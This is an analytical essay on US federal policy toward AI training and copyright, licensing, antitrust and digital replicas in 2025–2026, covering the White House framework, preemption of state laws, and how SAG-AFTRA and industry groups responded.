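By the time the action plan was due, Anthropic and Meta had won their California rulings on AI training. David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, was one of the officials responsible for the plan. He called the Anthropic decision a "positive ruling for AI". ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, noted that the news excerpt Sacks was commenting on left out the judge's findings about piracy.

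According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site that agreed with him, Sacks soon gave his own argument that training is lawful. He said that a model translates the relationships between words into mathematics, and called this "a transformation of the underlying work". He compared it to a person who reads widely and forms a point of view. But a change of format does not make a use transformative in the legal sense. If it did, scanning a novel would always qualify. Alsup and Chhabria had relied on the developers' new purpose, and converting text into numbers does not by itself establish such a purpose.

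The White House released the plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The 23-page document mentioned intellectual property once, in a passage about security risks to American AI companies and their "talent, intellectual property, and systems", according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025). The passage concerned theft from AI companies, not those companies' copying of authors' books. The law firm Skadden noted in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) that some developers had asked for a declaration that training is fair use. The plan did not include one. Jacobs reported in *Trump unveils aggressive AI plan focused on deregulation* that the plan addressed deepfakes, but mostly as a problem of fake evidence in court. The plan did not propose a general right over one's voice or face.

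The Association of American Publishers, which had spoken with the administration while it drafted the plan, was fairly pleased. In a statement made before Trump spoke that afternoon, it pointed out that the plan did not weaken copyright, although some technology companies had wanted it to.

Trump presented the plan at a summit hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. "You can't be expected to have a successful AI program", he said, if developers must pay for every article or book that a model learns from. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)* provides a transcript. He said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without violating copyright, that China was not making its developers pay, and that paying was "not doable" because it would take thousands of contract negotiations "for every time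 we use AI". He also said that "you can't copy or plagiarize an article". He was presumably referring to a model's output, since a developer has to copy an article to train on it.

The comparison with a human reader was close to the one Alsup had used a month earlier, and the Copyright Office had already rejected it. The complaint about contracts resembled Google's in March, though there is no evidence that Trump took it from Google. He overstated the difficulty, because a developer would negotiate over training a model, not over each use of it. But training may involve millions of works, and Techdirt's critic had argued that finding all their owners is daunting even for the largest companies and impossible for small ones. This is a serious practical objection to licensing works one at a time, but a weaker one to collective licensing, which the Copyright Office had suggested as a fallback.

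Trump also called for "a single federal standard", which seems to have been a complaint about state AI laws. Publishers Weekly took it to be about the use of copyrighted material, but copyright already has a single federal statute.

Administration officials then told Politico that the plan had no copyright section because the courts should decide whether training is legal, according to Complete Music Update (2025), a music industry newsletter. The newsletter suspected that Trump's team expected the courts to favor the AI companies, as the first two rulings had done. Sacks said on *All-In* that Trump had taken the side of fair use, according to NewsBusters' *Big Media Cartel 2.0*. The president and his adviser were thus publicly supporting fair use while other officials said the decision belonged to the courts. The two positions are compatible, and the administration put both in writing in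 March 2026.

Outside observers interpreted the plan's silence differently. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* described it as a surprising snub to the AI industry. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* suggested that it might reflect the limits of executive authority, but complained that the silence left developers exposed to unpredictable liability. The officials' account supports the center's guess better. A declaration in the plan would have pleased developers but would not have bound judges.

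In written testimony for a Senate hearing on July 16, a week before the plan came out, the law professor Lee (2025) had also advised Congress to "wait and see" how other courts, including the appeals courts, resolved the issues. He disagreed with Alsup's broader remarks on piracy and with Chhabria's on market dilution, and thought both judges had gone further than their cases required. There is no evidence that his testimony influenced the White House.

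### Executive Order 14365

In late 2025 the administration was more concerned with state laws. Sacks defended its plans in a post on X on December 8, after Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and other Republicans objected to losing their power to regulate AI. He argued that a model developed in one state, trained in another and sold over the internet is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. He said copyright would remain a federal matter (MRC Free Speech America, 2025), and that the courts were already working out how it applies to AI and would decide the issue.

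Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he told his science adviser and Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, to draft a legislative recommendation together. The recommendation was to set out a uniform federal policy that would override state AI laws that conflicted with the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order set no deadline. Both posts had also been responsible for the July plan.

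The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make a model alter truthful output. None of these measures could repeal a state law. The administration needed a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it, which is why it wanted a legislative recommendation.

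Copyright appears once in the order, in a sentence about the future national framework. Trump wanted the framework to ensure that "copyrights are respected", protect children, prevent censorship and safeguard communities. The order does not mention creators, fair use, licensing, or anyone's voice or likeness. A novelist could read the phrase as a promise that developers will need permission, but a developer who believes training is fair use could accept it without changing anything.

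The order was potentially more important for state replica laws. Trump barred the two advisers from proposing to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI, and allowed for exempting "other topics". Replica laws such as Tennessee's were not on the list, so the advisers could choose to spare them but did not have to.

### What had changed by March 2026

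The belief that training is lawful, which the White House included in its March 20 framework, dated back to at least July 2025, when Sacks and Trump both expressed it. Much of their reasoning matched what the developers had been arguing since the spring. Officials had also told reporters in July that they would defer to the courts, and Sacks had posted the same in December, but this position had not appeared in the Action Plan or in either executive order. In the framework, the White House made it formal policy and, as *Trump's copyright deal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) noted, acknowledged that there are arguments against its own view of training.

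The framework also asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how judges decide the training question, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. In July 2025 officials had only explained why the executive branch would not settle that question itself. OpenAI had complained in 2025 that no statute clearly protected training, but the framework did not ask Congress to write one. If Congress followed the administration's advice, it would not pass a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had announced two days before the Action Plan came out. The bill would let people sue over training done without their express consent.

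The administration has not publicly explained why it settled on this position. It may have expected to win in court, as Complete Music Update suspected, in which case it had little reason to fight over a statute. Its allies were also divided. On December 1, 2025, the New York Post reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and other prominent conservatives were urging the White House to reject the fair use argument. Leaving the matter to judges let Trump keep the view he had expressed in July without asking Republicans in Congress to vote for it.

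The framework's other proposals for creators had less precedent in earlier administration policy. Trump had complained in July 2025 about the number of contracts that licensing would take, and the White House suggested in the framework that Congress consider making it easier for rights holders to negotiate as a group. The proposal for a federal law on digital replicas had no counterpart in the Action Plan or either executive order.

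## What the framework says about training, licensing and likeness

Part III of the White House's three-page *National Policy Framework* (2026) contains its position on training and its new proposals for creators. The part has an opening sentence and four recommendations, a little over 200 words in all. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that the framework contains only requests to Congress and no orders to federal agencies.

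Most of the framework's thirty or so recommendations are worded as things Congress "should" or "should not" do. Kraus (2026) noted in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that only two use the phrase "should consider". These weaker requests, on collective licensing and digital replicas, are the two that would give creators something new.

| Subject | What the White House asks of Congress | Wording |
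|---|---|---|
| AI training | Do nothing that would affect the courts' decision on fair use | "should not" |
| Collective licensing | Let rights holders negotiate together with AI companies without antitrust liability | "should consider" |
| Limit on a licensing law | Leave out when or whether developers need a license | "should not" |
| Digital replicas | Protect people against unauthorized distribution or commercial use, with exceptions for speech | "should consider" |
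| Limit on a replica law | Stop people from abusing it to suppress speech online | "should" |
| Later action | Monitor the courts and evaluate whether creators or the law need anything more | "should" |

For both licensing and replicas, the White House states the limits more firmly than the protection.

### Training and the courts

In the opening sentence, the White House says that creators, publishers and "innovators" should have protection from AI outputs that "infringe their protected content". Infringing outputs are already unlawful, and none of the four recommendations adds a remedy. A newspaper whose article a chatbot reproduces has the same claim as before, and a romance novelist gets no help against machine-written books that copy nothing of hers.

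The first recommendation begins with the administration's belief that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". The White House gives no reasons and makes no exceptions. It does not distinguish a medical research model from a commercial one that writes novels, although the Copyright Office had expected some kinds of training to be fair use and others not. It also does not mention how developers get their copies, so the belief is compatible with Judge Alsup's ruling that Anthropic's training was lawful but its library of pirated books was not.

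*President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the White House press release issued the same day as the framework, comes closest to giving a reason. It says that AI must "make fair use of what it learns" to improve. This explains why the administration wants training to be lawful, but it does not address the four fair use factors.

The administration acknowledges that "arguments to the contrary exist" and supports letting the courts decide. Kraus thought the administration's refusal to approve training outright was perhaps the biggest threat to the AI industry in a document otherwise favorable to it.

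In the next sentence, the White House asks Congress not to "take any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question. This request applies both to legislation declaring training to be fair use and to legislation requiring an author's consent.

It is less clear whether the request also excludes a law that makes developers disclose which works they trained on. Such a law would not change the four fair use factors, but it would let authors find out whether a developer had copied their books, and some could then sue who otherwise could not. That would have an "impact" on the litigation in the ordinary sense. The narrower reading, which would allow a disclosure law, seems better because the sentence is about whether training "constitutes fair use", and disclosure does not affect that. Still, a member of Congress who opposed a disclosure bill could quote the sentence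 against it.

The framework addressed its request only to Congress, and the White House did not promise to stay out of the courts itself. The law firm Jones Day predicted in *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* that the administration would pursue some of the framework's aims without legislation. The Justice Department's brief for fair use in the OpenAI litigation, filed in September 2026, is consistent with that request.

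In its last recommendation, the White House asks Congress to keep monitoring copyright rulings and enforcement, then evaluate whether it needs to do more "to fill potential gaps or provide additional protections for content creators". Kraus suspects that filling gaps may be a euphemism for weakening creators' position if the courts rule against developers, because the administration seems to expect judges to treat developers better than any bill that could pass. The White House does not say what the gaps might be, so the wording allows his reading, but it names only creators as possible beneficiaries.

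The White House also does not say how long Congress should wait. One appeals court could not settle the question nationally, and a Supreme Court decision could be years away. Members of Congress could follow the advice to monitor the litigation and still disagree about when the courts had resolved the question.

### Why authors who bargain together risk antitrust liability

The White House suggests that Congress consider "licensing frameworks or collective rights systems" so that rights holders can negotiate payment from AI companies as a group. They need permission to do this because antitrust law treats novelists who sell training licenses as competing businesses. A labor exemption lets employees bargain through a union, but it generally does not cover independent authors who license their copyrights.

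Suppose 500 novelists agree that none of them will license a book for training for less than $1,000. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department, defines price fixing as an agreement among competitors to raise, lower, maintain or stabilize prices. Once someone proves a plain price-fixing agreement, the novelists cannot defend it by showing that $1,000 was reasonable. Criminal penalties include up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company, or up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

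The novelists might avoid naming a price and instead refuse to license anything until the developer improves its offer. The commission gives an example of competing optometrists who refused to treat patients on a vision care network's plan. The network eventually raised its rates, and the commission treated the optometrists' agreement as illegal price fixing. A developer could make much the same complaint about the novelists.

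Some collective licensing is already legal, however. The music organizations ASCAP and BMI sell blanket licenses, which let a broadcaster play any song in a large catalog for one fee. The Supreme Court held in *BMI v. CBS* (1979) that a blanket license is not automatically an antitrust violation. An appeals court upheld the license the next year, reasoning that CBS could still buy rights directly from individual songwriters. The Copyright Office noted that both organizations also operate under long-standing antitrust settlements that the Justice Department oversees.

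Authors could probably set up something similar for AI training today, provided that each member stayed free to make separate deals. The Copyright Office thought the law could be clearer and encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance, including on whether an exemption would help. The Authors Guild told the office that antitrust risk was the obstacle to collective licensing. The Motion Picture Association saw no need to change the law, and the Association of American Publishers thought a change would be premature. This division is unsurprising, since a studio with thousands of films can negotiate alone, while a single novelist has little leverage with a developer.

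An antitrust exemption would mainly let small copyright owners jointly refuse to license their work. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Deborah Ross introduced on June 10, would let independent musicians and songwriters negotiate jointly with large music platforms and generative AI companies, or jointly refuse to license to them, without liability under federal or state antitrust law. It would cover those who own their copyrights and earned less than $1 million from licensing them in the previous year, or who qualify as small businesses. The negotiations could not be about price alone, and musicians in similar positions would have to receive equal treatment.

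The bill has what looks like a drafting error. One of its conditions is that the negotiations involve only independent music owners and large music platforms. An earlier part of the same sentence protects musicians who negotiate with AI companies, but this condition, read literally, would remove that protection when the company does not run such a platform. The sponsor plainly intends to cover those negotiations too. *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians* (Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, 2026) describes the bill as allowing joint negotiation with AI developers. The bill did not originate with the framework, since musicians' groups had backed a version in 2023. It would do nothing for novelists, illustrators or photographers.

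The bill also leaves open whether a developer needs a license at all, which is what the White House wants. Under the framework, any licensing law "should not address when or whether such licensing is required". Baker Botts therefore describes the proposal as permissive rather than compulsory. Copyright owners could form a group and ask for money, but a developer could decline to negotiate and rely on fair use.

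Even with this limit, licensing legislation could affect fair use rulings. The Copyright Office would count lost license fees as market harm where a licensing market exists or is likely, but it said the fourth fair use factor may favor the developer if the barriers to licensing cannot be overcome. An exemption that made collective licenses practical could therefore strengthen authors' cases even if Congress never mentioned fair use. It would make no difference before Judge Alsup or Judge Chhabria, who both refused to count lost training fees. But another court might accept the office's view, and the exemption the White House recommends would then influence a fair use ruling, which another of its recommendations tells Congress to avoid.

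### What group bargaining is worth while fair use is unsettled

An antitrust exemption lets owners bargain together, but what a developer will pay still depends largely on whether it expects to lose in court. Section 504 of the Copyright Act ordinarily allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work (U.S. Code, *Title 17—Copyrights § 504*, 2025).

**Illustration, with invented works and probabilities.** The owners of 10,000 books, all eligible for statutory damages, form a group under an antitrust exemption. They offer to settle with a developer that has already trained a model on the books. At the $750 minimum, a court that held the training unlawful would award:

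10,000 × $750 = $7.5 million

If the developer puts the chance of that ruling at 30 percent, its expected liability is:

0.30 × $7.5 million = $2.25 million, or $225 per book

An appeals court then rules for a different developer in a similar case. This developer lowers its estimate to 10 percent:

0.10 × $7.5 million = $0.75 million, or $75 per book

The group's members, books and exemption are unchanged, but the threat of a lawsuit is worth a third of what it was. If the developer were certain to win, the threat would be worth nothing. Refusing to license future training would not help the owners much either, because the developer could buy and scan the books.

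The illustration leaves out several factors that would affect the price. A court can award far more than $750 per work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. At the roughly $3,000 per work that Anthropic agreed to pay over its pirated library, both expected figures would be four times as large. A developer might also pay extra to avoid legal fees or an order restricting its model. Other factors would lower the price. Owners who had not registered their copyrights in time could not claim statutory damages, and an anthology counts as one work however many stories are in it. Owners outside the group could also still sue, so a settlement would give the developer only part of the certainty it wanted.

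The biggest omission is that a license can include things fair use does not provide, such as clean files, unpublished material or prompt access to new articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, written by a law scholar, argues that fair use and licensing are not mutually exclusive. Google won fair use cases over image search and book scanning and still pays publishers to feature their journalism in its News Showcase, which suggests that a fair use victory would not end all licensing. A newspaper with a private archive has something to sell even if training is lawful, but a novelist whose paperback anyone can buy depends much more on the ruling.

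Legal uncertainty already affects the licensing market. The Copyright Office observed that some companies may have bought licenses to avoid legal risk or to get better material, while reliance on fair use may have discouraged other deals. Current prices are therefore a poor guide to what training licenses would cost if the law were settled.

### What the replica proposal covers

The White House suggests that Congress consider protecting individuals against "unauthorized distribution or commercial use" of AI-generated replicas of their "voice, likeness, or other identifiable attributes", a suggestion that does not cover making the replicas.

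Distributing a voice replica is different from using it commercially. If a producer clones a famous singer's voice for a track at home, listens to it and deletes it, he has done neither. If he posts the track online for free, he has distributed the replica, whether or not he earned anything. If he plays it privately to a record company in the hope of selling the song, he has arguably made commercial use of her voice without releasing the track to the public.

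Covering free distribution would make the federal protection broader than the many state laws that apply only to advertising and merchandise. The Copyright Office's 2024 proposal also covered free distribution, but only by people who knew the replica was unauthorized, a requirement the White House does not mention.

A film studio that scans an extra and stores a replica for later productions is a harder case, because the studio made the replica for business reasons but has not yet put it in a film. The word "use" suggests that the extra would have no claim until the studio did something with the replica, by which time it might be in a finished film. To protect performers earlier, Congress would have to cover the making of replicas or regulate the contracts that permit them, as California has done.

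A company that sells voice-cloning software might also fall outside the proposal, because its customers make and distribute the replicas. Tennessee holds some toolmakers liable, but the White House does not propose doing so.

The proposal covers only AI-generated replicas, so it would not have helped Bette Midler, because Ford hired a human singer to imitate her. It may still be very broad, since the White House does not define "other identifiable attributes", which might include a distinctive way of moving or a comedian's catchphrase. The White House also does not say whether the protection would outlast a person's death, whether a performer could sign it over to a studio, or what a website would have to do after a complaint. Kraus suggested that Congress could use the NO FAKES Act, which has detailed provisions on such questions.

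### The exceptions for speech

The White House wants "clear exceptions" for news reporting, satire, parody and any other expressive work that the First Amendment protects. A parody imitates someone to comment on that person, as when a comedian clones a senator's voice to mock the senator's speeches. Satire may use the imitation to comment on something else, as when a cloned film star complains about airline food. A news program might play a fake recording of a candidate to report that it is fake. Other expressive works could include a documentary that recreates a historical figure's voice from letters.

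Even the named exceptions are difficult to apply. CSET warns that parody, satire and other expressive uses may be hard to tell from unlawful ones. For example, an AI clone of a pop star singing a mildly silly song might be a parody of her or just a way to attract her listeners.

The general exception for expressive works is a bigger problem, because songs and films are expressive works. If Congress exempted all of them, the producer could clone the singer's voice on a record, and performers would have little protection in the industries where they work. The White House avoids this by exempting only works "protected by the First Amendment". But, as in Tennessee, nobody would know whether the exception covered the producer's song until a court decided the constitutional question.

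Congress could make the exceptions clearer by describing the permitted uses. For example, it might allow a replica in a documentary unless viewers would mistake it for a real recording. But any such list will leave out some legitimate uses. Even so, the White House, unlike the Copyright Office, seems to prefer fixed exceptions.

The White House adds that Congress should prevent people from using a replica law "to stifle free speech online". It does not say how people might do that, but false complaints are an obvious possibility. A politician could demand that a website remove a satirical clip, and the website might comply because removal is cheaper than a lawsuit. A penalty for knowingly false complaints would discourage this, but it would not help if the politician sincerely believed the satire was unlawful.

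### Which state laws might survive

In Part VII of the framework, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It says states should not regulate AI development, penalize developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", or unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. It asks Congress not to preempt state zoning laws, rules for a state's own use of AI, or "laws of general applicability", including particular laws that protect children, prevent fraud or protect consumers.

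Neither list mentions copyright or digital replicas. In Part I, the White House asks Congress not to preempt generally applicable child protection laws. CSET points out that Part III contains no such protection for state laws on deepfakes and identity. Those laws would not necessarily be preempted, but their supporters would have to show that they fit one of the general exceptions.

Laws that make developers disclose their training data are the most exposed to preemption. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of that data, including whether any of it is copyrighted. Kraus takes "AI development" to mean creating a model, as opposed to using one, and choosing training data is part of creating a model. California could reply that disclosure protects consumers and leaves developers free to train as they like. But the law applies only to AI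 developers, so it is hard to call it generally applicable.

The older right of publicity is probably the safest. Kraus explains that "general applicability" can mean that a law covers a whole area of conduct without singling out the subject in question. The rule in *Midler* fits this description because it applies to human impersonators as well as machines. The newer replica laws fit it less well because many deal specifically with digital imitations. But the White House also includes "particular laws" to protect consumers, which might cover a specialized statute with that purpose. New York's disclosure rule for synthetic performers in advertising could survive on that reading, but perhaps not on the narrower one.

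The protection for activities that are lawful without AI is hard to apply because it depends on how the activity is described. California and New York require the heirs' consent for certain digital replicas of dead performers, but a director can usually cast a look-alike actor as a dead film star without asking her heirs. These laws burden the use of AI for something lawful if the activity is portraying the star in a film, but casting a look-alike is not really the same activity if the activity is making the star appear to give a performance she never gave. The White House does not say how specifically to describe an activity, so Congress would have to decide or leave it to judges.

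The clause on third parties could undercut Tennessee's liability for toolmakers. The maker of a voice-cloning program could argue that the state was punishing it for its customers' conduct. Tennessee would answer that it punishes the company for its own decision to distribute a tool whose primary purpose is unauthorized cloning. This answer is stronger for a program that clones one named singer than for a general-purpose model that can imitate anyone, but the maker of a general-purpose model probably isn't liable under Tennessee's law anyway.

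California's rule on replica contracts looks more secure. It covers agreements between performers and companies that want to use their digital replicas, and it does not tell developers how to build a model. A company can comply by describing the intended uses with reasonable specificity, which would be hard to call an undue burden. However, the rule singles out digital replicas, so it might not count as generally applicable.

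A new federal replica law could displace state laws even if Congress did not enact Part VII. The White House does not say whether the federal right should replace state laws or set a minimum that states could exceed. It said in its press release that the framework could succeed "only if it is applied uniformly across the United States", which suggests replacement, but it also promises in Part VII to respect states' rights. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), expected that Congress might combine narrow preemption provisions with savings clauses, which list state laws that remain in force. It predicted immediate disputes over which state laws had survived.

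The White House says Congress "should" preempt burdensome state laws, but only that it "should consider" a federal replica law. If Congress did only the first, a singer might lose some of her state protection without gaining a federal right to replace it.

Later drafts in Congress proposed different forms of preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) described the affected laws as those related to AI development, which would threaten training disclosure more directly than replica rights. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).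 Until Congress enacts such a law, companies must keep complying with state disclosure requirements and replica restrictions, as the law firm Kilpatrick advised in *Big Headlines, Modest Impact*.

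## Why SAG-AFTRA and other industry groups welcomed the framework

SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors, singers, broadcasters and other performers, welcomed the framework on March 26, 2026. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, and the Copyright Alliance had welcomed it on March 20, the day the White House released it. All three want AI companies to license the works they train on, yet they praised a document in which the administration said that training is lawful. The union's reasons differed somewhat from the studios', because the studios had copyrights to protect and most of the actors in their films own none.

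### What the union endorsed

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* quotes most of the union's statement, but its headline overstates the union's support. The statement "welcomes" the framework as a whole and uses the words "strongly support" only for the proposed federal law on digital replicas.

The union first said that its members' performances, voices and likenesses are "not raw material to be used without consent". It then agreed that disputes over unauthorized training "should be adjudicated by the courts without the need for new legislation", but it did not endorse the administration's belief that training is lawful.

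The union wanted the free market in licensing to "continue to thrive" and wanted to be able to bargain for "fair revenue shares" itself. The White House suggested letting "rights holders" negotiate as a group but did not mention unions or revenue shares. The union also praised the framework for recognizing that workers must share in the benefits of AI. The nearest passage is in Part VI, where the White House writes that workers "must benefit from AI-driven growth" through skills training and new jobs. It does not propose paying performers whose work developers use.

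Finally, the union urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act quickly, but with strong protection for free speech. It said control over digital clones "cannot harm the freedom of expression our industry relies upon". Actors play real people in biographical films and satire, so an overly broad replica law could reduce the work available to them.

TheWrap and Fox News both reported the statement, but neither quoted SAG-AFTRA on the framework's request that Congress override state AI laws. The overridden laws could include state replica laws that protect the union's members.

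### Why a likeness law helps actors more directly than a copyright ruling

Suppose an AI company trains a video model on films without permission, and one actor has supporting roles in a dozen of them. The studios normally own those films, because copyright law treats a film actor's performance as a work made for hire. If a court rules that the training was unlawful, the studios can collect damages or charge for a license, but the actor gets a share only if a contract provides for one.

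If somebody then uses the model to put the actor's face and voice into a film he never made, the actor has a claim of his own, at least in states with a suitable law. The NO FAKES Act would give him one nationwide. SAG-AFTRA reported that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its executive director and chief negotiator, said in a 2024 podcast that the gaps in state law were a reason for federal protection.

The union still has a stake in copyright. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Crabtree-Ireland said that members typically do not own the films and music they perform in, but benefit when the owners license them because the union has bargained for that benefit. He also objected to the use of copyrighted works as "training fodder" for systems that produce competing works. His objection is close to the market dilution theory that Judge Chhabria later set out. If that theory prevailed in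 court, however, the union would have to get its members' share from the studios, which would be the ones suing.

### Whether the union wants new legislation

The union's remark about "new legislation" is hard to reconcile with its lobbying. In August 2025, the union endorsed the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records. Crabtree-Ireland called the bill "much-needed", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025). In February 2026, six weeks before the statement on the framework, he praised the CLEAR Act, which would make companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *What They’re Saying* (2026) quotes him calling it "a necessary baseline".

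The union probably meant that Congress need not legislate on whether training is fair use. If so, there is no contradiction, because the TRAIN Act would not change fair use law. Under the act, a developer that ignored a subpoena would be presumed to have copied the work. It could rebut that presumption, or admit the copying and argue that it was fair use.

The union does not seem to have changed its mind about the TRAIN Act either. Senator Peter Welch's office still listed it as a supporter in a release about a roundtable with musicians, held on April 22 according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists* (2026). But the union chose its words carelessly, and an opponent of the bill can now quote it as saying that training disputes need no new legislation.

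### The studios, copyright owners and musicians

Charles Rivkin, who heads the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, commended the administration for acknowledging the disagreement over AI training and called the courts "the proper forum". *MPA Statement on White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds only to the part on intellectual property and creators, as its full title indicates. Rivkin also backed the NO FAKES Act and repeated word for word the framework's list of exceptions for parody, satire, news and other protected expression. Studios need those exceptions at least as much as actors do, because they make films about real people.

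Case-by-case rulings also suit the studios because studios can be on either side of a copyright dispute. They sell licenses to their own films but may need fair use when they borrow from others' work. Amazon, a member of the association, also develops AI models. The association had already praised copyright law as "inherently adaptable" in its *MPA Statement on U.S. Copyright Office's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

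Keith Kupferschmid, chief executive of the Copyright Alliance (2026), said his organization and many other creative groups had long believed that judges should decide fair use. He also thanked Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, for a draft bill she had released two days earlier, and especially praised its provisions on AI training.

The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, told its members more directly that the White House considers AI training fair use. But it described leaving the question to the courts as "a concession to creators" because they could still challenge unauthorized uses. Creators already had that right, and the White House could not have taken it away by itself, so this was a concession only in comparison with asking Congress to legalize training.

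The groups tended to describe the framework as firmer or friendlier to creators than its text.

| Group | How it described the framework | What the White House wrote |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | A call for Congress to pass a law against replica abuse | Congress "should consider" a federal framework |
| Motion Picture Association | Recognition that free-market licensing is "a vital tool" | Congress "should consider" enabling collective negotiation; there is no mention of a free market |
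| Copyright Alliance | Recognition that free-market licensing is "crucial" to the creative economy | The same passage, which does not discuss the creative economy |
| Recording Academy | A direction to lawmakers to develop replica protections, and a promise not to override state police powers | Congress "should consider" the protections; states keep the power to enforce "laws of general applicability" |

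The point about licensing matters most. To copyright owners, a free market means they can refuse to license and the government does not set the price. The framework is compatible with this because it proposes no compulsory license. But the White House also told Congress not to address whether developers need a license at all. None of the three groups, the studios' association, the Copyright Alliance and the Recording Academy, mentioned that limit.

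The Recording Academy was also hopeful about state replica laws, saying the framework "potentially" preserves those in Tennessee, Illinois and California. The qualifier matters because it is unclear whether such laws are generally applicable.

### Why they preferred judges to Congress

Blackburn's draft would have declared that training on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use. Copyright owners would prefer that to years of litigation. But they knew that Trump and his advisers disagreed, as Complete Music Update's *Copyright Alliance welcomes separate AI documents published by White House and Congress* (2026) pointed out, so they preferred the courts to an amendment that might favor AI companies. This explanation is convincing because Trump could veto a bill that required permission for training and sign one that made permission unnecessary, so asking Congress to do nothing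 protected owners from the worse outcome.

The Copyright Alliance (2025) had given other reasons in comments to the White House the previous October. It argued that judges had adapted fair use to the photocopier, the VCR and the internet, and could do the same for AI in the more than fifty lawsuits then pending. It also worried that if developers thought Congress might create an exception for them, they would have an incentive to wait for it instead of paying for licenses.

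Complete Music Update wrote that the mixed court rulings so far had probably given AI companies more reason to negotiate licenses. Uncertainty about how courts will rule could therefore benefit copyright owners even before they win a case.

AI companies had also said they preferred the courts. The Copyright Alliance quoted OpenAI and Google, which had told the Copyright Office in 2023 that existing law was adequate. Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*, found that groups that disagreed about training itself shared this preference for the courts in their October comments. They could agree because each side found some encouragement in the two California rulings. On March 25, at a discussion hosted by Axios (2026), the lawyer Graham Ryan said he expected at least three more fair use decisions that year.

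Kupferschmid's praise for Blackburn's draft is more awkward, because in the same statement he cited the Supreme Court's view that "bright-line rules" are inappropriate for fair use, and the draft contained one. A partial defense is that the court was explaining how judges should apply the present statute, which Congress is free to change. But in October the Copyright Alliance had also told the White House that there was "no need at this time" to change copyright law, so it seems to have wanted Congress to legislate only in the Alliance's favor.

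Like the actors' union, the Copyright Alliance made an exception for disclosure. It wanted the government to require developers to keep records of the unlicensed works they train on and make those records publicly searchable where appropriate.

### What the union won from the studios

On the day the union welcomed the framework, Crabtree-Ireland told a labor conference in Washington that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. The union was between rounds of talks on a new film and television contract. *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reported that one of the union's ideas was a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used such a character would pay a fee that made it cost as much as a human actor.

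Replica laws do not solve the problem of characters like Norwood. The union's contract calls them "synthetics" and defines them as AI creations that look like real performers but are not recognizable as any identifiable person. A synthetic can therefore take an actor's job without giving anyone grounds to complain that it copies their likeness.

*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources told TheWrap the fee was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The union and the studios reached a tentative deal without it on May 2. The studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If the producer and the union cannot agree, the union can take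 the dispute to an arbitrator and seek more than a human actor would have earned.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", and according to RedShark News, critics within the union think the test is too vague to hold. But the contract does require the producer to show that the synthetic is better than both a real actor in person and a digital replica of one. If a producer says that a fall from a cliff is too dangerous for a stunt performer, for example, the union can ask why the producer does not use a replica of a performer, who would have to consent and be paid. Crabtree-Ireland expected the whole process to take about a month, and thought that the delay and the risk of losing would discourage producers. Producers would have known the cost of the Tilly tax in advance, whereas the cost of arbitration is uncertain. It is too early to say which would have been the better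 deterrent.

The contract is more definite about replicas. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Replicas that a producer makes from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor, get the same protection as replicas from scans.
- A producer needs a business reason to ask for a scan, and must limit who has access to the replica.
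- During a strike, a producer may not use a replica where its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.
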